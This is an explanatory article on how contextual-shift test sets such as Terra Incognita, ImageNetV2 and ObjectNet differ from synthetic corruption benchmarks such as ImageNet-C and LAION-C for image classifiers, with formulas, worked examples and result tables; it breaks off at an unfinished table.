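# Benchmarks for contextual distribution shift in image classifiers, and how they differ from synthetic corruption benchmarks

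## What a change of context is, and why it can break an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of classes. A classifier that names dogs correctly in parks and gardens may fail on a dog lying on a bookshelf, because most of the dogs in its training photographs were outdoors. This kind of change in surroundings, with the classes unchanged, is a contextual shift, and since about 2018 researchers have built sets of test photographs to measure how much it lowers accuracy. Synthetic corruption benchmarks instead use programs that add noise, blur or fog to existing photographs and leave the object in its original setting.

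### Why average loss favours the background

Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to train and test one. Researchers randomly split a collection of labelled photographs into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's numbers, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well the network classifies new images. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying mix of images and labels.

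The ordinary fitting rule is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write xᵢ for the i-th training image, yᵢ for its correct label, f(xᵢ) for the model's answer and ℓ for a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Over n examples, ERM looks for the f that makes this average as small as possible:

L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. A confident wrong answer therefore raises the average loss much more than a confident right one, which adds almost nothing.

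The formula does not distinguish the object's pixels from the pixels around it, so any cue that predicts the label can lower the average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Its strength may even vary within the training data, with 80% of cows on pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, but ERM pools the two collections and ignores the difference. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) argues that gradient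 descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, tends to pick up strong and simple correlations. A patch of green is usually simpler to detect than the outline of a cow.

Arjovsky and colleagues also work through a case small enough to solve by hand. A quantity Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second quantity X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. X₂ plays the part of the grass: it goes along with Y but does not produce it. The best least-squares prediction of Y from both is

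Ŷ = X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ² X₂ / (σ² + 1)

With σ² = 10, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11, and with σ² = 20 they are 1/21 and 20/21. The prediction depends almost entirely on X₂ because X₂ is less noisy. If someone then sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the prediction is very wrong, while the rule Ŷ = X₁ is as accurate as before.

A test set from a random split will not reveal that a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, because the cows in the test set also appear on grass. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather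 than shape.

### The kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference in distribution between a model's training data and the data people test or use it on. Suppose a training set contains 500 photos of dogs, 440 of them outdoors, and 500 photos of cats, 440 of them indoors. The context is everything in a photo other than the animal, including the lawn or living room, the weather, the light, and objects such as a ball. If users then send the model mostly photos of dogs on sofas and cats on lawns, the classes are the same but the contexts they usually appear in have changed.

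Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by which probability changes. In a covariate shift, the frequency of the images, p(x), changes, but the rule from image to label, p(y|x), does not. For example, photographs of dogs on sofas become common, but their correct label is still "dog". In a concept shift, the rule changes. For example, the people who labelled the training set might have written "dog" on every photograph that shows both a dog and a cat, while the new users want "cat" for those photographs.

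Contextual shifts are mostly covariate shifts, but for a classifier that relies on the background they come close to concept shifts. Of the 500 animals outdoors in the training set, 440 are dogs, so an outdoor animal is a dog 88% of the time. In a collection where half the outdoor animals are cats, it is a dog only 50% of the time. The relationship between background and label has changed, even though the whole image still determines the label in the same way.

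Contexts can also move in two ways, either by changing in proportion or by being new altogether. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, write both down in one notation. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d, where a domain might be a hospital, a camera or a type of scene. Training draws on domain d with weight q_d(train) and testing with weight q_d(test):

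P(train) = Σ q_d(train) P_d  and  P(test) = Σ q_d(test) P_d

In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training set. A model that learned cats and dogs from living rooms and gardens must recognise them on beaches and in snow. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training set and only the proportions change, as when cats on lawns go from a small minority of cats in training to half of them in testing. Domain generalisation is usually scored by average error over the new domains, and subpopulation shift by error in the worst domain. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear, since a test domain may occur in the training set at a very low frequency. If 60 of 1,000 training photographs show outdoor cats, testing on outdoor cats is subpopulation shift, but if only two do, the case is hard to distinguish from domain generalisation.

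### What changing the proportions does to a score

Images that share a class and a context, such as cats outdoors, form a group. A hypothetical model scores 95% on each of the two common groups and 60% on each of the two rare ones.

| Group | Model's accuracy | Share of images, test set like the training set | Share of images, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs outdoors | 95% | 44% | 25% |
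| Cats indoors | 95% | 44% | 25% |
| Dogs indoors | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| Cats outdoors | 60% | 6% | 25% |

When the rare groups make up 12% of the images, average accuracy is 0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 60 = 90.8%. When they make up 50%, it is 0.50 × 95 + 0.50 × 60 = 77.5%. Average accuracy drops by 13.3 points although the model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 60% in both cases.

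A second invented model does not use the background and scores 89% on every group. It scores 1.8 points lower than the first model on the first test set and 11.5 points higher on the balanced one. The two models are equally accurate when the rare groups make up about 17% of the images. Anyone who chose between them on a random split of the original collection would therefore pick the model that depends on the background. The second model has the higher worst-group accuracy whatever the proportions, but worst-group accuracy is often measured on very few images. With 60 photographs in a group, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 6 points.

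### Terra Incognita

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) was one of the first papers to carefully measure this kind of failure on real photographs. It begins with an example from a commercial tagging service, which labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of a cow by the sea, the service's top five labels included no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

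The researchers measured this with camera traps, fixed cameras in the wild that fire when they sense heat or movement. A camera trap photographs the same background repeatedly, and no photographer picks the angle or waits for good light. They chose 20 camera locations at random from the American Southwest, a region small enough for the wildlife to be much the same at each camera. The dataset has 57,868 images, each showing one of 15 kinds of animal or no animal. Photographs taken on even days at ten of the locations formed the training set, apart from a small share kept for validation. Photographs taken on odd days at those ten formed the test set for seen locations. Nine other locations formed the test set for unseen locations, and the last was used for validation. Alternating the days kept seasonal changes from adding a second shift to the comparison.

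The classifier was Inception-v3, a widely used network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The error rates below exclude the empty images.

| What the classifier received | Error at seen locations | Error at unseen locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
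| Cropped, counting a burst of frames as correct if any frame is | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

Cropping out most of the background cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background seems to matter a good deal. But the gap grew in relative terms, and the cropped images still differ in lighting, angle and type of camera, which all change with the location. The study therefore measures the combined effect of these differences and the change in background.

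Some other explanations for the gap between seen and unseen locations look weak. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets. Training on all the images from each training location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on crops at unseen locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Results also changed little as the number of training locations rose from two to ten, though Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would narrow the gap. They also estimated that a class needs about 500 training examples to reach a given error at seen locations and about 10,000 to reach it at unseen ones. The twentyfold difference is a rough estimate, because the lines behind it fit the scattered data points loosely. Detecting animals carried over to new locations better than classifying them did, with the models' scores on a standard detection measure falling only from about 77% to about 71%.

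The gap is smaller now but hasn't closed. On animal crops from the same collection, the best model compared in *WildIng* (2026) reached 91.70% accuracy at seen locations and 84.47% at unseen ones. The crops are not quite the same as those used in 2018, but the error at seen locations is about what it was then, while the error at unseen ones has fallen from nearly 20% to about 16%. Accuracy drops more on other camera-trap data. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study in which it went from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% elsewhere. The paper also notes that many current systems first run a general animal detector and then pass only the crop to a species classifier.

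Results also vary widely between locations. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a large model for biological images, at 546 camera traps without training it on any of them individually. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps and was between 50% and 80% at 162. The researchers also note that the background at a single camera changes as plants grow and seasons pass, so a model that fits this month's images may do badly on next month's.

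### Context as evidence

Beery and colleagues use location as a stand-in for context. Other researchers define context differently, and no definition is generally accepted. In *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) review several definitions, which range from the time of day, season and temperature to any information beyond an object's local visual features. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) call the notion "ill-defined" and show that the choice of definition changes which photographs count as out of context. If context means the things that normally appear with cows, then cows standing on pavement are out of context because there is no grass. White cows on a grassy field behind a giraffe are in context under that definition, but out of context if context means the overall gist of the scene.

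Context can also help identify an object. A blurred grey slab is hard to identify alone, but in front of a monitor on an office desk it is probably a keyboard. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people looking at low-resolution images named objects about as accurately from the context alone as from the object's appearance alone. But relying on context can mislead a model. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) cites work in which models that handle both images and text recognised objects less well in unexpected scenes, and named absent objects that would have suited the scene.

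Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested how backgrounds help and hurt classifiers by cropping images to the object before classifying them. On ObjectNet, a test set with deliberately varied backgrounds, cropping raised one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it barely changed that classifier's accuracy but lowered that of SigLIP2, a model trained on images paired with text, from 82.1% to 77.2%. Part of that loss may come from crops that missed the right object, and the researchers propose combining the predictions made with and without cropping. The background seems to be informative for fungi, since many species grow in particular surroundings. Cropping lowered accuracy on fungi even when the classifier had been fine-tuned on crops, from 47.6% for the version that used whole images to 45.0%.

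## Synthetic corruption benchmarks since 2018

Synthetic corruption benchmarks can reuse photographs that already have labels, whereas photographs of objects in unusual settings, such as cows on beaches, are slow to collect. The best-known synthetic corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) presented a first version, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the version researchers still use.

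### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which cover 1,000 classes, and wrote 15 programs that imitate common image defects.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion of the camera, zoom (the camera moving quickly towards the object) |
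| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption programs has five severities, ranging from barely noticeable to almost unrecognisable. Each photograph yields 75 corrupted versions, and the full set contains 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud.

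Researchers may train a network on ImageNet, other data, and standard alterations such as cropping and mirroring, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. The benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that were not in the training data. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on one kind of blur did not perform well on other kinds, so training on the test corruptions would make a network look more robust than it is. For tuning, researchers can use four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and a change in colour saturation.

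### From error rates to a corruption score

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix hard and easy tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(s,c) for the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

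CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + … + A(5,c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A network can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on everything, including clean photographs. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images, E₀ for the classifier and A₀ for AlexNet, at every severity:

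Relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5E₀] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c) − 5A₀]

Suppose a network has a clean error of 24% and errors of 36%, 44%, 54%, 64% and 72% at five increasing severities of fog, which add up to 270. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, and suppose its errors in fog are 58%, 65%, 72%, 78% and 87%, which add up to 360. The network's corruption error is 270/360 = 75%. Its relative corruption error is (270 − 5 × 24)/(360 − 5 × 43.5) = 150/142.5, or about 105%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but fog raises its error by 30 points on average, compared with 28.5 for AlexNet.

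In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, then a standard network, had a clean error of 23.9%, an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed" between AlexNet and ResNet, since most of the improvement came from better overall accuracy. Some newer designs did better. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE was 68.2% and its relative mCE 88.6%. A larger version, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

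Because the mCE divides a classifier's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error, a one-point improvement counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. The weights therefore depend on the strengths of a single old network. Many later papers report plain error or accuracy instead, and their figures are not on the same scale as the mCE.

### What the programs control and what they leave alone

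Every corrupted image has a clean version that shows the same object from the same angle. If a classifier labels the clean image correctly but the blurred one incorrectly, the blur caused the error. Beery and colleagues could not isolate a cause this way in their camera-trap comparison.

Comparing each clean image with its corrupted twin also shows changes that average accuracy hides. If a corruption turns 8 correct answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy falls by only 5 points although 11 answers have changed. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the twins to predict which images would fail in physical tests, where the pictures were recaptured from a screen or a print. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average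 probability it gave the true class under synthetic corruption. The 20% of images with the lowest probabilities contained 67% of the failures in the mild screen tests and 45% in the mild print tests. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image captured 58% and 36%. Swapping the corruption scores between images of the same class made the predictions worse, so the scores contain information about the individual picture.

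The label is also known without anyone inspecting the result, because the program starts from a labelled photograph. Researchers can set the severity of the corruption and trace how accuracy declines as damage increases. They can't do this with natural photographs, though some later tests gain similar control by generating images. New tests are also easy to make, since they need only new code. ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released alongside ImageNet-C, turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. When the picture gradually changed scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

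The corruption programs leave the object, its pose and its surroundings unchanged. If a program adds noise to a photograph of a cow on grass, a classifier that relies on green can still do so as long as the green is visible. The weather corruptions do involve context, since context includes weather and lighting, but the snow program draws snow over the existing picture rather than moving the cow to a snowy field. A classifier could do well on ImageNet-C and still depend heavily on the usual background, so whether corruption scores predict accuracy on new photographs has to be tested by experiment.

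### Training on distorted pictures

The most common way to raise a score on ImageNet-C has been data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. One of the best-known methods, *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), makes three altered versions of a photograph, each by applying one to three random operations such as rotation, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It blends the three with random weights, then blends the result with the original, again with a random weight. Mixing in the original keeps the final image close to it, whereas a long chain of operations alone can leave an image unrecognisable.

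AugMix also changes the loss. The network sees the original and two different blends, and it gives each a set of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. With M as the average of the three, the extra term is

JS = (1/3) × [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The term is zero when the three predictions agree. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy on the original plus a multiple of JS, which pushes the network to give the same answer however the picture has been altered.

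To follow the rule about test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix any operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. In 2019 AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Small differences in mCE between papers may not be meaningful, since the original benchmark paper reported an mCE of 76.7%, not 80.6%, for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted set of small pictures in ten classes, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time. Random operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, blending lowered it to 13.1%, and the JS term lowered it to 11.2%.

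Removing the test corruptions by name may not be enough. AugMix never blurs a picture, but it does overlay shifted copies of the same picture, and the result looks much like motion blur. Its corruption error on motion blur fell by 18 points, more than on most other corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied this effect systematically. They first described each alteration by what it does to a network's internal features. If φ(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for image x, the description of an alteration t is the average change it causes:

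f(t) = average over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

They then drew a large sample of alterations from a training scheme and measured the distance between the average description of a test corruption and the nearest alteration in the sample. They used the nearest alteration rather than an average over the sample because a network seems to need only a few relevant examples. For example, when they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

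Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training operations to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks did better on a corruption when their training had included something similar. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that the features used to measure distance describe it badly.

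If gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C. The table gives plain error rates, averaged over corruptions and severities. The last column shows how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training carried over to the new corruptions, as a share.

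| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | n/a |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of operations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| Stylized ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of Gaussian noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

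AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian trains on a type of noise that ImageNet-C includes, and it loses almost all of its advantage on the new set. The broader methods keep more than half of theirs, so part of the progress was real. The new set does not seem to be harder in general, since five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent drop.

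Even the 60% for AugMix depends on which ten corruptions are in the set. Every method helped on one new kind of noise, and hardly any helped on a corruption called inverse sparkles. Without that noise and the checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Ten or fifteen corruptions are a very small sample of the ways a picture can be degraded. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions into dissimilar validation and test sets. They consider the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

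### LAION-C and models trained on the web

ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they were not trained on. This was a reasonable assumption for networks trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many current models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large web-scraped collection, for the names of the corruptions and related ideas. They easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model that does well on blur may therefore have learned to handle it from such pictures, so its score does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar corruption.

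Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they hoped would be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour | Tile size 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions shifted by 8% of the width, to 20 regions by 200% |
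| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 vertical sections to 60 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes to 1,000 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches to 1,200 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes the squares of a 14 × 14 grid alternately lighter and darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

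The benchmark contains 131,040 test images, made by applying each distortion at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs. So that people can take the same test, it merges ImageNet's narrow classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and tool, and excludes photographs that fit more than one. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%.

The claim that LAION-C images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C images rests on three kinds of evidence. The first is the search, and the second is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, computed here on the features of a web-trained model. This distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The third is that models are less accurate on LAION-C, which is the weakest evidence because a distortion can be hard without being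 unfamiliar. At the highest severity, for example, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so even a model trained on millions of such pictures would have little information to identify it.

Li and colleagues trained a large model directly on the distortions to check whether the task was possible. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. The images therefore contain enough information for much better scores, though some of that information may be in the background rather than the object.

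For the human comparison, 19 students completed a total of 11,400 trials in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice rounds used other distortions so that nobody could get used to the test distortions in advance. The accuracies below are averages over the five severities.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
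|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Across all six, the best model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%. The best human results averaged 55.2%, and the average human results were 47.0%. Two general-purpose chatbot models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues write that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead on such tests a few years earlier.

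Most of the lead comes from the last three rows. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines together, the best people and the best models are about level, and at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines people beat every model. EVA's training included filling in hidden parts of images, which may have prepared it for pictures covered with shapes and stickers. The time limit may also have held people back. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so "the best person" on each row is the best of a handful of students.

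The models also seem to reach their answers differently from people. Li and colleagues compared the mistakes of people and models using error consistency, κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right 60% of the time, e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they agree on 68% of the images, κ is 0.16/0.48, or about 0.33. The measured values stayed below about 0.45, and the mistakes of the more accurate models were no more human-like.

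Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognised heavily covered objects from the background visible between the stickers. LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, keeps objects in their original surroundings, so a model can use the water around a hidden boat to identify it.

### Recent scores

ImageNet-C is still useful. In *LAION-C*, the rankings of 40 strong models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models came out in the same order on both. *DINOv3* (2025) compared several large models by training a simple classifier on each one's fixed features. Three had almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, between 88.4% and 89.3%, but their ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, were much further apart, at 19.6 for DINOv3, 22.7 for PEcore and 30.0 for SigLIP 2.

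Training on blurred images does not make a model immune to blur, because blur still removes detail. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from two families, CLIP (trained on 400 million captioned images) and DINOv2 (trained on 142 million unlabelled images). Ordinary edits such as compression and contrast changes often shifted the models' internal representations of an image considerably, and glass blur cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.

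Researchers still use the harder synthetic sets. In *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of ways to make vision transformers more efficient, two small models averaged between 47% and 51% on ImageNet-C-bar at the highest severity. On ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 other corruptions, they averaged between 41% and 43%.

*Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that one vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and 16.2% on LAION-C at severity 3. The paper also tests methods that adjust a model during testing, using only the unlabelled test images. Its own method raised the two scores to 60.6% and 26.3%. Tent, an older method that makes a model more certain of its own predictions, raised the ImageNet-C score almost as much, to 58.1%, but lowered accuracy on LAION-C to 0.84%. The model was wrong about most LAION-C images to begin with, so greater certainty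 probably reinforced its mistakes.

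## New photographs as test sets, and whether corruption scores predict them

ImageNet-C and LAION-C alter photographs that already belong to a test set. In 2019 two groups of researchers collected new photographs to test networks trained on ImageNet. One group repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as it could, and the other paid people to photograph household objects in unusual positions and places. Researchers could then check whether a network that handles noise and blur well also handles new photographs well.

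### ImageNetV2

By 2019 researchers had been tuning networks on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so the networks might have become suited to those pictures. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Crowd workers followed the original instructions to pick the pictures that matched each class, and the researchers sampled 10,000 of these.

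Every network did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 13 percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write S and S′ for the old and new test sets, D and D′ for the distributions they come from, and L for a network's error rate:

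L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)]

L(D) − L(S) is the effect of tuning on the old pictures, L(D′) − L(D) is the effect of a difference between the distributions, and L(S′) − L(D′) is the chance variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, chance changes measured accuracy by about one point at most, far too little to explain the drop.

To separate tuning from a difference in distribution, the researchers compared many networks. If tuning were the cause, the most recent networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning on the old pictures. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

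accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on the original test − 20.2

Each point gained on the original test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures in their pool, the networks scored almost the same as on the original test, so small choices in selecting photographs can change scores by more than ten points. The new pictures do not seem to be harder for people, since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

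Nobody chose or recorded the backgrounds in ImageNetV2, so the drop can't be attributed to context.

### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) controlled the background directly. Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. To avoid these patterns, the researchers recruited 5,982 crowd workers to photograph objects at home, following instructions on their phones. Each worker read a description of an object, usually one to four words long and without a picture, and checked whether they had one. The instructions then specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). The worker lined the object up with an animated box on the screen that showed the pose.

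For ObjectNet, a program chose the room, rotation and viewpoint at random, so a teapot was as likely to be assigned to a bedroom as to a kitchen. Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000. They removed the 23% of submissions that were photographs of screens, and another 20% from places where many workers shared the same rooms, because these would have repeated the same backgrounds. ObjectNet has no training set, and its rules forbid tuning a model on its images.

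ObjectNet covers 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these 113, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap remained large. The shared classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, and most ObjectNet pictures show the object near the centre with nothing in front of it.

The drop combines the effects of room, rotation, viewpoint, phone cameras and indoor light. Cropping each picture to the object gives a rough idea of how much the surroundings matter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and its successor, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), report tests of networks on cropped pictures. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above the figures Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points above the later study's own, lower results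 for whole pictures. Even a 25-point gain over the best published result would have left accuracy below that on ImageNet. Cropping also removes other objects that the network might have named instead, so not all of the gain comes from removing a misleading background.

Random assignment did not remove every link between an object and how it appears. Barbu and colleagues note that people hold some objects more often than others, and that some are harder to rotate. All the objects are also small enough to move around a home, so ObjectNet has no cows, boats or beds.

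### Effective and relative robustness

Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on new photographs too, so a higher score on a shifted test may only reflect general improvement. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted clean error from corruption error to address the same problem.

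Taori and colleagues compare each model with what ordinary models of the same standard accuracy achieve. Write acc₁(f) for model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) for the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A method can raise ρ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both tests. A second measure, relative robustness, therefore compares a model f′ trained with the method to the same model f trained without it:

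τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 can serve as β. For ResNet-152, it predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is about 0.3 points. The table applies the same line to an invented network and three invented training methods.

| | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected, β | Effective robustness, ρ | Relative robustness, τ |
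|---|---|---|---|---|---|
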